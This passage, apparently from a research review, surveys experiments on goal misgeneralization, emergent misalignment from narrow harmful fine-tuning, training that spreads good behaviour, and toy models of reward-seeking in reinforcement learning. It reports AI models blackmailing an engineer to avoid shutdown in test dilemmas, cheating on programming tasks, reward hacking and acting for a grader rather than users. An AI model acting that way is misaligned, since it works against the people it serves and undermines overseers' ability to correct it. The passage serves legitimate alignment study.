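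|---|---|---|
| 1: up or left | 28 | 6 |
| 2: corner, through the cheese if possible | 126 | 47 |
| 3: cheese | 329 | 85 |

Regret fell and complexity rose at each transition, as the theory predicts. Later in phase 3, the complexity estimates fell although the policy barely changed, which suggests that training produced a simpler implementation of the same behavior.

Not every agent passes through all three phases. Elliott and colleagues chose these settings because they produced two transitions in the highest share of runs. When $\gamma$ was 0.99 and $\alpha$ was 0.6 or 0.7, every run went straight from phase 1 to phase 3. With a higher $\gamma$, wasted steps reduce the agent's return less, so it gains less by replacing its random mixture of moves with a direct path to the corner.

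### Stopping early, and never seeing the cheese move

If training stops in phase 2, the agent has a proxy goal. The mouse finds the cheese only if the cheese lies on some shortest path to the corner, which is true for 29% of random placements. The designers would see an agent that moves competently but often ignores the cheese. Elliott and colleagues note that stopping their example run after 2,000 training steps would have produced this result.

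The free energy formula gives the order of the phases correctly, but gradient descent kept the simpler policies much longer than the formula implies. The LLC estimates for phases 2 and 3 differ by about 200, and the corner policy loses about 0.37 more reward per episode on average. With these values, the formula puts the crossover at about 4,600 episodes. In a later set of runs with the same settings, only 35% of agents had reached phase 3 after 5,000 training steps, each using a whole batch of episodes.

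If $\alpha = 0$, the cheese is always in the corner during training, so a policy of going to the corner earns the maximum reward. There is then no crossover, and longer training cannot remove the proxy, as with a parcel robot whose lamps are never misplaced.

The LLC estimates in the table do not explain why the agent learns the corner policy in this case, because they measure how regret rises across all placements of the cheese, including random ones. At $\alpha = 0$, a change that spoils the agent's behavior only on random placements does not increase regret in training. An explanation would require comparing the two policies again, using only levels with the cheese in the corner.

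### How strong the gridworld test is

This is the most direct test so far of whether complexity theory applies to goals, because it measures regret, complexity and behavior in the same agents. But it tests whether agents learn simple policies before complex ones, not which of two goals they learn when both fit the training equally well. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the corner policy misses the cheese in more than 40% of training episodes. A proxy goal in a deployed model would more likely have earned almost full reward during training.

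The researchers also chose the proxy by putting the cheese in one corner so often. They could not have used their LLC estimates to predict the proxy before training, because those estimates require trained weights.

Spatial goals make the difference in complexity unusually large. In phase 1 the agent doesn't have to look at the grid, and finding the corner requires much less information than finding the cheese. "Help the user" and "get the user's approval" may both require a detailed understanding of the user, so the difference between them could be small, and either one could be simpler.

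Finally, these networks had to learn to recognize the cheese from scratch, whereas a pretrained language model already represents many of the concepts involved in its possible goals. In the grammar experiments by Warstadt and colleagues, more pretraining made models rely more on the intended feature. The order of goals in a network trained from scratch may therefore not carry over to a pretrained one. A commenter on Grietzer's post was also concerned that the maze network is too weak to show how smarter agents make decisions.

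### Looking inside the gridworld agent

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, studied how the same network changes internally. A susceptibility measures how the complexity of one part of the network would change if training started slightly more often from a particular state $s$. They estimated it by sampling many slightly altered weights $w$ around the trained weights $w^*$:

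$$\chi_C(s) = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[\,(G(w) - G(w^*))\,\delta_C(w),\; G_s(w) - G(w)\,\big].$$

Here $G$ is the usual regret and $G_s$ is the regret when every episode starts from $s$. The factor $\delta_C$ restricts the first term to changes in part $C$ of the network. A positive value means that more episodes from $s$ would make that part more complex.

In phase 1, when the policy still ignored the cheese, a few starting states already stood out. In these states, the cheese was next to the corner and the mouse started along the wall on the other side of the corner. Moving up and left takes the mouse to within one step of the cheese without reaching it. Only about 20 of the 14,520 states fit this description.

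To test whether these states mattered, Elliott and colleagues removed them from training. As a control, they removed the mirror-image states near the opposite corner.

| Training levels | Runs | In phase 3 after 5,000 steps | In phase 3 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states | 105 | 35% | 91% |
| Control states removed | 100 | 37% | 89% |
| Near-miss states removed | 100 | 18% | 67% |

Some distinguishing cases therefore have far more influence than others. A likely reason is that in the more influential cases, an agent heading for the corner sometimes finds the cheese by accident, and a policy gradient method learns from such accidents. In most other states where the two goals differ, the agent rarely gets close enough to the cheese. The free energy formula does not capture this because it depends on the average regret, not on how easily the agent can find a better policy.

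The study also found internal differences that did not show in the agents' behavior. At the start of phase 3, the mouse went straight to the cheese from every direction, but the susceptibilities fell into two groups, one for states that the corner policy had already handled well and one for the remaining states. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the network kept a simpler routine for the first group and added a more complex one for the second.

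If this is right, an agent that behaves correctly could still contain machinery from an earlier proxy goal. Other results from the study complicate this explanation. When the researchers tried to steer agents away from the cheese by altering their internal activity, the agents were harder to disrupt in states that the corner policy handles well. But this difference was larger in agents that had skipped phase 2 than in those that had gone through it, the opposite of what a leftover routine would produce. Agents trained with $\alpha = 1$ had no reason to favor the corner, but they also usually treated one or two directions differently, and the directions varied from run to run.

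### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

If a few informative levels can change an agent's goal, developers could try to find such levels and use them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this approach, called minimax regret training. Ordinary training minimizes average regret over a fixed mixture of levels. Minimax regret training looks for a policy $\pi$ whose regret $G$ is as low as possible on the worst distribution of levels $\Lambda$:

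$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda G(\pi; \Lambda).$$

In this setting, the agent can see which level it is in, so one policy can be optimal in all of them, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum therefore has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every distribution of levels, including the one after deployment. Unlike the free energy argument, this guarantee does not depend on which goal is simpler.

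In practice, a second algorithm, the adversary, picks levels on which the current agent seems to have high regret. If the agent ignores the cheese, levels with the cheese far from the corner have high regret, so the adversary picks them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two such methods with domain randomization, the standard method, which draws levels from a fixed mixture. The simpler one replays high-regret levels from earlier in training. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to them.

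They used three maze tasks and varied the share of levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal:

- **Cheese in the corner.** Domain randomization misgeneralized unless the share was around 10%. All the regret-based methods worked at 1%, and some worked at lower shares.
- **Cheese on a dish.** The proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese. Domain randomization worked from about 1%, and regret-based methods also worked at some lower shares.
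- **Keys and Chests.** Domain randomization again needed about 10%. ACCEL did better or worse than this depending on how it estimated regret.

These results and the 2% that sufficed in CoinRun show that no single share of varied levels is safe for every task. Much longer training on the dish task made domain randomization only slightly more robust. The crossover formula predicts some improvement from longer training, but the small effect suggests that developers cannot rely on longer training to compensate when distinguishing levels are rare.

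The adversary's success depended on accurate regret estimates. When the researchers gave ACCEL the exact best score for each level, it avoided goal misgeneralization in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. Without these scores, ACCEL has to estimate the best score as the highest that any earlier version of the agent achieved on that level. In Keys and Chests, agents seldom score well by chance when chests are rare, so this estimate is too low and the level seems to have little regret. ACCEL then did worse than domain randomization.

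The methods also failed when distinguishing levels were absent or too rare for the adversary to find. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. With edits that could do so, ACCEL prevented misgeneralization even when the original mixture contained no distinguishing levels.

Developers can use minimax regret training without knowing the proxy in advance, but they need levels that expose the proxy and a reward that is correct on those levels. A maze program can always check whether the mouse reached the cheese. But when an AI system judges code whose faults are too subtle for the human engineer to find, the engineer would label the examples incorrectly even if an adversary selected exactly the right ones.

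## Experiments on how narrow training spreads in language models

Unlike the gridworld mouse, a pretrained language model has already learned many concepts when fine-tuning begins. Training it on one kind of behavior can change many of its other behaviors.

The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in many other contexts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a larger set of 48. When the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course, most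 of the broad misalignment disappeared.

The insecure code fits at least two rules, "write insecure code" and "behave badly". This resembles the case where training data fits both an intended goal and a proxy, except that the researchers supply bad examples on purpose. Unlike most experiments on inductive bias, this one also concerns values.

### A model that gives bad advice only about medicine

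In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked why models learn the broad rule. They note that experts surveyed in advance failed to predict that models would learn it.

Researchers fine-tuned a 48-layer language model on about 6,000 medical questions with harmful answers. Afterwards, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Another language model graded the answers. In the usual scheme, an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

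Training a model to give bad advice only about medicine was surprisingly difficult. Soligo and colleagues first mixed in good advice on other subjects, but the model became generally misaligned even when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. Cutting the bad advice to about a twelfth of the data removed the general misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

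What worked was a KL penalty, a training term that keeps a model's outputs close to those of a reference model. The full loss was

$$L = L_{\text{medical}} + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}},$$

where $L_{\text{medical}}$ is the usual loss on the bad medical answers. The term $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model on advice about other subjects, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty adds what the medical data lack, which is cases where the two rules call for different behavior. With a large $\beta$, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

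Some models trained with a smaller $\beta$ also scored 0% on the general questions, but they became misaligned when the researchers scaled up the weight changes from fine-tuning. These models had learned the broad rule too weakly for the test to detect. Scaling did not have this effect on models trained with a large $\beta$, and Soligo and colleagues used those as their narrow solutions.

### Tests of efficiency and stability

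Soligo and colleagues compared a broad and a narrow solution for each of three kinds of fine-tuning. The simplest kind adds a single learned vector to the model's internal activity at layer 24. The other two use low-rank adapters, which leave the original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and add the product of two much smaller matrices:

$$W = W_0 + AB.$$

In the first test, they multiplied each learned change by a range of factors and measured the loss on the bad medical answers at each resulting norm. This measures each solution's efficiency, much as Varma and colleagues had measured that of the two circuits in grokking. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, and even that loss was higher than the broad solution's.

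The second test added noise. If $x$ is the learned change and $y$ is random noise at right angles to it, the altered version is

$$x' = \sqrt{1 - \varepsilon^2}\, x + \varepsilon y.$$

When $x$ and $y$ have the same norm, $x'$ has that norm too, so the test does not favor a solution just because it is larger. As $\varepsilon$ grew, the narrow solution's loss rose faster than the broad solution's for all three kinds of fine-tuning, so the broad solution is flatter by this measure.

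Finally, Soligo and colleagues took models that had learned the narrow solution, removed the KL penalty, and continued training on the bad medical answers. The models reverted to the broad solution and became generally misaligned.

The broad solution fits the medical data better than the narrow one, so training would favor it even without any preference for small norms or flatness. These tests therefore do not show that inductive bias decided between two equally good solutions. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the narrow solution, which was trained with an added penalty that usually raises the loss on the main task. The reversion test partly answers this concern, because training could have improved the narrow solution once the penalty was removed, but it moved to the broad one instead. The procedure may still have missed a better narrow solution.

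In a November 2025 talk, Soligo and colleagues also said that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they had not tested whether the measures predict how a model will generalize. They calculated efficiency only after training both solutions, when they already knew which one ordinary fine-tuning produces.

Their method does offer a way to get the two solutions needed to compare goals. With a suitable penalty, researchers could train one copy of a model to do what users want and another to seek users' approval, then compare the two on data where both goals call for the same answers. The researchers would need to know both goals in advance and have examples that distinguish them.

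### Why a narrow rule might fit less well

"Behave badly" fits medical data better than "behave badly if the question is medical", even though both rules call for the same answers on that data. The researchers tentatively suggest that this is because the model applies the narrow rule's condition imperfectly, an error it can't make with the broad rule, which has no condition.

Even if language models are very good at recognizing medical questions, a little uncertainty is enough to raise the loss. A question about jaw pain, for example, might be medical or dental. If the model puts a 95% probability on the question calling for bad advice, and so gives the bad answer a probability of 0.95, its loss is $-\ln 0.95$, or about 0.05. If it confidently misclassifies the question as non-medical and gives the bad answer a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6, about 90 times as much.

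A narrow model can therefore have a higher loss even if it gives bad answers a higher probability on average. Suppose the narrow model gives bad answers a probability of 0.96 on 95% of medical questions and 0.01 on the rest. Its average probability is 0.91, and its average loss is 0.27. A broad model that always gives them a probability of 0.90 has a loss of 0.11.

The higher loss of the narrow solutions fits this explanation but could have other causes. The explanation makes a more specific prediction, that a narrow model should be less confident in its bad advice on questions that are less clearly medical. The researchers had not tested this when they proposed the explanation. The explanation also assumes the more puzzling part of the result, that the model has a single way to "behave badly" that covers both medicine and politics.

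### Other learning schedules

If the broad solution is only one of several good ones, a different path through training might lead to a better-aligned model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for such a path by varying the learning rate schedule while fine-tuning a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice. Some schedules lowered the learning rate smoothly, while others repeatedly raised it again, which might move the weights to a different minimum of the loss.

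They then looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score. The largest difference in score was about 17 points out of 100 on 24 test questions, but it shrank to about 2 points on 320 questions about harmful behavior and about 4 points on 200 ordinary user questions. The large difference on the small test was therefore mostly noise. Overall, runs that fitted the bad advice better were more misaligned.

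This agrees with Soligo and colleagues' finding that the narrow solution has a higher loss. It is only weak evidence that no better-aligned solution exists at a similar loss, because every run started from the same model and used the same data. Zhang and colleagues leave measuring sharpness to future work.

### Effects of length and format

Surface features of the training data can strongly affect how far misalignment spreads. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, just 40 safe examples seemed to cure the misalignment, and further risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid cure largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

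They also did not find a consistent link between the onset of misalignment and sudden turns in the weights, although earlier work had reported one. They reproduced the basic effect of emergent misalignment but conclude that existing demonstrations may overestimate how robust it is. Response length is unlikely to explain the efficiency results, because Soligo and colleagues measured both solutions on the same medical answers.

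Nadaf's results raise doubts about the role of intent. Fine-tuning a model with 14 billion weights on insecure code produced misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time. When the code was presented as educational, the rate was 4.5% to 8.0%, although this framing should have lowered it if intent mattered.

The format of the training data also affects how much misalignment it produces. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad medical advice as computer code that contained the same advice, and rewrote insecure code as advice. Across the models and datasets they tested, the code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than the advice versions. The usual test questions resemble requests for advice, so part of what looks like a broad change in values may depend on how similar the test is to the training data.

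### Predicting which questions get bad answers

Li, Dai and colleagues tested this idea on 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's internal activity on each prompt and calculated how far it was from the average activity on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data got more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset.

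This comes closer to a real prediction than the efficiency tests, because the distances come from the model before fine-tuning. But the correlation overstates how well the method works for a single prompt, because the researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer that gave the best result. Many other layers did show the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues predicted scores for individual prompts with a different method, which used internal activity before fine-tuning and explained 20% to 50% of the variation.

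Both methods predict where misalignment will appear after training on bad data, but not which rule a model will learn when two rules fit the data.

The results also bear on whether these models learn one general bad goal. Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different bad datasets had nearly the same internal direction for misalignment, and that removing it made them behave better. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports similar overlap in the weight changes.

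Li, Dai and colleagues found much less agreement between datasets with different formats. In one model, the directions learned from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated), while those learned from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%.

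Fine-tuned models also differ in how they misbehave. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and flattery, in 104 fine-tuned models. Models with the same score on the eight standard questions often differed widely in which behaviors had increased. Saying that a model "became evil" is therefore too vague to predict what it will do.

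### Good behavior that spreads

Anthropic studied the opposite problem of making good behavior carry over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could take a harmful action, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action after training on different data, averaged over three such tests.

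| Added training data | Amount of text (tokens) | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI acts well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | 3% |
| More dilemmas with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only talks with them, so these conversations are much less like the test. Training on them nevertheless worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the test. It also gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit of misaligned behavior, whereas training on the test-like dilemmas did not reduce misalignment on held-out audits.

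The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%.

In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a further experiment, the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

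The failure of the test-like data shows that training does not always favor the broader rule. Examples of an AI refusing to commit blackmail fit both "act ethically" and "don't take the bait in this kind of scenario". If the broad rule were always more efficient, these examples should have improved behavior on the audits too. Perhaps they did not because the model already behaved well in most conversations, so a small change limited to these scenarios was enough. This is speculation, since Kutasov and colleagues did not measure the efficiency of either rule and say they cannot fully explain why their methods work.

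### Reinforcing beneficial traits

Researchers at OpenAI found that good behavior can also spread from reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a standard training mix with conversations in which the model earned rewards for traits such as truthfulness, caution about risk and openness to correction. A comparison model received the standard mix and the same amount of computation. The model trained on beneficial traits did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations and significantly worse on three. Across all 53, it scored 9.1 percentage points higher on average.

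In a stricter test, the added conversations were all about health. The resulting model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. For example, its score rose from 0.14 to 0.40 on an evaluation of how often models avoid cheating when given impossible programming tasks.

The researchers also trained a model on conversations about beneficial traits but rewarded general helpfulness instead. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten evaluations, while a model rewarded for the traits themselves improved significantly on seven. The spread therefore came from the rewarded behavior, since the conversation topics alone were not enough to produce it.

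Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, much as Soligo and colleagues had done. The table shows how far the scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Evaluation | Model before reinforcement learning | Model trained on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical answers) | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Alignment questions | −0.46 | −0.07 |

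Both models became much worse at medicine, but the damage spread far less in the model trained on beneficial traits. Earlier training can therefore affect how broadly the same kind of bad data changes a model. The comparison does not show that the beneficial traits caused the difference, because the other model had received no reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning of any kind might have had a similar effect.

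### Pretraining and the cost of a rule

A linear model shows how earlier training can determine how far a behavior spreads. Suppose fine-tuning has to raise the score of bad medical answers by 1, and the model has two features it can use. One has strength $g$ and favors bad answers on every subject. The other has strength $m$ and is active only for medical questions. The smallest weights that fit are $(g, m)/(g^2 + m^2)$, and they raise the score of bad answers on other subjects by

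$$\frac{g^2}{g^2 + m^2}.$$

If the general feature is twice as strong as the medical one, 80% of the change spreads to other subjects, compared with 20% if it is half as strong. With $g = 2$ and $m = 1$, a solution that affects only medical answers has a norm of 1, while the smallest solution has a norm of 0.45. The calculation is the same if the general feature makes answers better instead of worse, so a preference for small weights can spread good behavior as easily as bad. Both solutions in this example fit the data equally well, unlike the solutions Soligo and colleagues compared.

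Nadaf found something like the general feature in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same answers after prompts that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious. The differences in internal activity between the two kinds of prompt were similar across four unrelated subjects, including code and medicine. Blocking the shared part of these differences during harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But blocking it also prevented the bad behavior that the training data taught directly, so the experiment did not separate the broad rule from the narrow one.

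Nadaf also measured the loss along the weight directions that harmful fine-tuning had changed. None of these directions was flat, and their total curvature was about seven times that of random directions, so a small movement along them changes the model's outputs a lot. This fits another result from Soligo and colleagues, that for a given norm the broad solution affects the model's predictions for pretraining text more than the narrow one does. Nadaf's finding does not contradict their noise test, which compared how well each solution withstands noise proportional to its own size.

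The clearest evidence that earlier training matters comes from work that held the fine-tuning fixed. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pretraining and alignment fine-tuning, in which they trained models on documents about the models' intended behavior. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then learn different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on.

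Kutasov and colleagues think something similar explains the blackmail. Claude's safety training at the time consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, so in an unfamiliar scenario the model may have fallen back on expectations about how an AI would act, learned from pretraining text that included science fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

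Models also differ greatly in how far bad training spreads. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on the same 13 datasets and calculated how much of the possible increase in bad behavior occurred. If $r$ is the rate before fine-tuning and $r'$ the rate after, this is

$$\frac{r' - r}{1 - r}.$$

The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. The two newest models had the lowest values. Differences in earlier training may explain part of this range. The fine-tuning method may also have lowered the value for Qwen3.8-27B, because the adapters left a major component unchanged in 48 of its 64 layers.

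Bad advice and ethical advice both draw on a distinction between good and bad characters that is common in pretraining text. None of these experiments tested whether helping users is a more efficient aim for a pretrained model than winning their approval.

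## Measurements of which traits spread in large-scale reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning could easily teach a language model to work for approval, because every update depends on how a grader, such as a reward model or an automatic check, scores its answers. Researchers have begun to measure which traits become more common during this training, especially reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model acts on its beliefs about what the grader will reward, regardless of what the user or developer wants.

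### How reinforcement learning changes a pretrained model

Most theorems about gradient descent assume a fixed dataset, and many assume weights that start near zero. Reinforcement learning on a language model meets neither condition. The model trains on answers it generates, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Training can't reinforce a strategy that never appears in those answers. If a model uses some strategy once in a million answers, there is about a 90% chance that the first 100,000 answers won't contain it.

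The result of reinforcement learning depends heavily on what the model could already do. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning selects among strategies from the pretraining data and can match different strategies to different problems. Improving the strategies sometimes mattered less than selecting them. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) argues that training can also combine simple skills into new strategies. In Qwen2.5 models, some rewards unrelated to correctness raised mathematics scores about as much as rewards for correct answers did, perhaps by bringing out abilities from pretraining. Olmo and Llama models gained little from such rewards.

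Across eight language models and seven training algorithms, one dominant direction of weight change carried most of the gains in reasoning, and the weights moved along it at a nearly constant rate. Extrapolating from an early part of training kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance and made training up to 2.5 times faster. These tests measured only reasoning, so they don't show whether early checkpoints also predict a model's goals. A change in goals that rarely affects reasoning scores could lie in one of the smaller directions of weight change.

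If developers add a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, with the starting model as the reference, the best compromise between reward and closeness is the policy

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting probability of the answer $y$, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two answers with the same reward keep their original odds, as in guess and check.

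### Why the more common motive can win

Training without such a penalty can widen the odds between two equally rewarded behaviors. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, showed this in a toy model with a few possible behaviors. Behavior $i$ has probability $\pi_i = e^{\theta_i}/\sum_j e^{\theta_j}$ and reward $r_i$. Gradient ascent on the average reward $\bar{r}$ changes the weights as

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \pi_i\,(r_i - \bar{r}).$$

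The factor $\pi_i$ appears because the model learns about a behavior only when it samples that behavior. If two behaviors both earn the highest reward, the more common one gets larger updates, so the difference in their frequency grows.

For example, suppose a model at first fails a task 90% of the time. It succeeds 6% of the time because it is trying to help the user and 4% of the time because it is trying to please the grader. Success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0. The equation gives these probabilities as training continues:

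| Failure | Success, to help the user | Success, to please the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | 4% |
| 10% | 73% | 17% |
| 1% | 91% | 8% |

If the two motives swapped starting values, the wish to please the grader would end at 91%. The swap would not change the success rate at any point in training, so the success rate would not show which motive became dominant.

When two behaviors earn different rewards, their starting probabilities mainly affect how long the lower-reward behavior lasts. Geodesic considers a model that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly but can cheat successfully on all of them. If the model rarely cheats at first, it learns to solve tasks honestly and begins to cheat only after much more training. In simulations that used small random samples of behavior, some runs learned to cheat sooner because they happened to sample cheating in the first few steps. Geodesic presents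 these results as illustrations and does not claim that language models behave the same way.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) provides direct evidence that training can change traits that the reward ignores. Koller studied the strange wording in some models' written reasoning and proved that it can drift without limit under reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, but not under supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. In experiments, the drift appeared when models had to learn reasoning tasks that the base model could not already do.

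### A toy model of reward-seeking

Alex Meinke of Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, asked when a rare habit of reasoning about reward would take over. In the toy model of *Physics of RL* (2026), the average reward in one environment (one kind of training task) is

$$J = p\,r + (1 - p)\,s.$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model seeks reward, $r$ is its average reward when it does, and $s$ is its average reward when it doesn't. Meinke calls $r$ the reward-seeking skill and $s$ the local skill, which represents habits that work in one environment and don't involve thinking about reward.

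Training can change all three quantities. If $x$ is the log-odds of reward-seeking, gradient ascent gives

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a\,p(1 - p)(r - s),$$

where the learnability $a$ sets how fast training can change this tendency. The two skills have learnabilities of their own. Reward-seeking spreads only while it earns more than the local skill, so the outcome is a race. If the local skill catches up first, reward-seeking stops spreading.

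The number of environments affects which traits spread, because some of what a model learns in one environment transfers to others. Every environment has a grader, so reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader will reward, might transfer well, while local skills, such as knowing the quirks of one programming task, might not transfer at all. If reward-seeking transfers completely and local skills do not, then with $N$ environments reward-seeking gets $N$ times as much reinforcement relative to each local skill.

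An example with invented numbers shows how many environments this takes. Suppose reward-seeking starts at a small probability $p_0$ and earns 0.8, while the local skill starts at 0.5. Both have the same learnability. As long as $p$ is small,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{1}{p}\right) \approx -N a\,(r - s).$$

Reward-seeking takes over if $p$, the share of answers in which the model seeks reward, rises to about 1 before the local skill reaches 0.8. Solving for the local skill as well gives a threshold of roughly $N = 1.2/p_0$ environments, where $p_0$ is the starting value of $p$. The threshold is about 1,200 environments if the model starts out seeking reward in one answer in a thousand, and about 12,000 if it starts at one in ten thousand. Dividing a fixed amount of training among the environments slows reward-seeking and the local skill equally, so the threshold stays the same.

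This relationship is a straight line on a log-log plot, and *Physics of RL* reports a nearly straight line from simulations. Meinke also simulated differing environments, with more transfer between similar ones. More environments still favored reward-seeking, provided that it had an average advantage in skill and transferred at least as well as the local skills.

The prediction depends mostly on those two conditions, and it can reverse if thinking about the grader doesn't help a model earn more reward at the start, or if ordinary skills transfer better. Arithmetic, for instance, also transfers across many tasks and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. Reasoning about the grader may also reduce the reward a model earns, especially if training penalizes long answers. As a next step, Meinke proposes building small language models in which researchers can measure or set the skills, learnabilities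 and transfer, then testing whether the equations predict what happens.

### Measuring the pressure on a trait

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can compare explanations for the change. Teun van der Weij's team checked the framework on several models and reinforcement learning pipelines. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. This agrees with the toy model, but Meinke worked on both, so they are not independent evidence.

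Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, developed a separate framework from the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. Its basic form is easy to derive for a language model. Let $z(y)$ be 1 if the answer $y$ shows the trait and 0 otherwise, and let $w(y)$ be the factor by which an update multiplies the probability of $y$. The trait's frequency then changes by

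$$\Delta \bar{z} = \sum_y \pi(y)\,(w(y) - 1)\,z(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z).$$

The second step works because $w$ averages 1 under the old policy. The trait spreads if the update, on average, makes the answers that show it more probable.

Suppose 30% of a model's answers mention the grader. These answers succeed 70% of the time and the others 60%, which makes 63% overall. If an update multiplies each answer's probability by $1 + 0.5(R - 0.63)$, where $R$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the share that mentions the grader rises by

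$$0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 \times (0.7 - 0.6) \approx 0.01,$$

or about one percentage point. The last three factors are the $p(1-p)(r-s)$ of Meinke's model.

A trait can spread without causing success. For example, if a model mentioned the grader mostly in long, careful answers, and those answers succeeded because they were careful, mentioning the grader would still spread. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. Their estimates closely tracked the changes in language models trained with GRPO, a common algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt.

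Measurements like these can explain why a trait spreads on the training tasks. To predict a goal, researchers also need to know what the model will do when the trait no longer leads to reward. A model that only picked up the habit of mentioning graders may ignore them in a real conflict, whereas a reward-seeker would do what they reward.

### Tests on OpenAI's o3

Reward-seeking is hard to detect from behavior alone because a reward-seeker may behave exactly as intended. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming task by hardcoding the expected test results, but doesn't because it expects the grader to notice. This is reward-seeking without reward hacking (earning reward through actions the designers did not intend). Reward hacking can also occur without reward-seeking, as when a simple game agent exploits a faulty score without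 any concept of a grader.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a model's behavior changes with its beliefs about the grader. It used checkpoints (copies saved at different stages) from a training run of o3, OpenAI's reasoning model. The run trained capabilities without safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

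To change a model's beliefs, the researchers fine-tuned it on invented papers, news articles and textbooks. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded a certain coding style and another authority wanted the opposite style. A second copy of the model received documents with the two preferences swapped. If $f$ is a style, $G$ the grader and $D$ the other authority, the measure is

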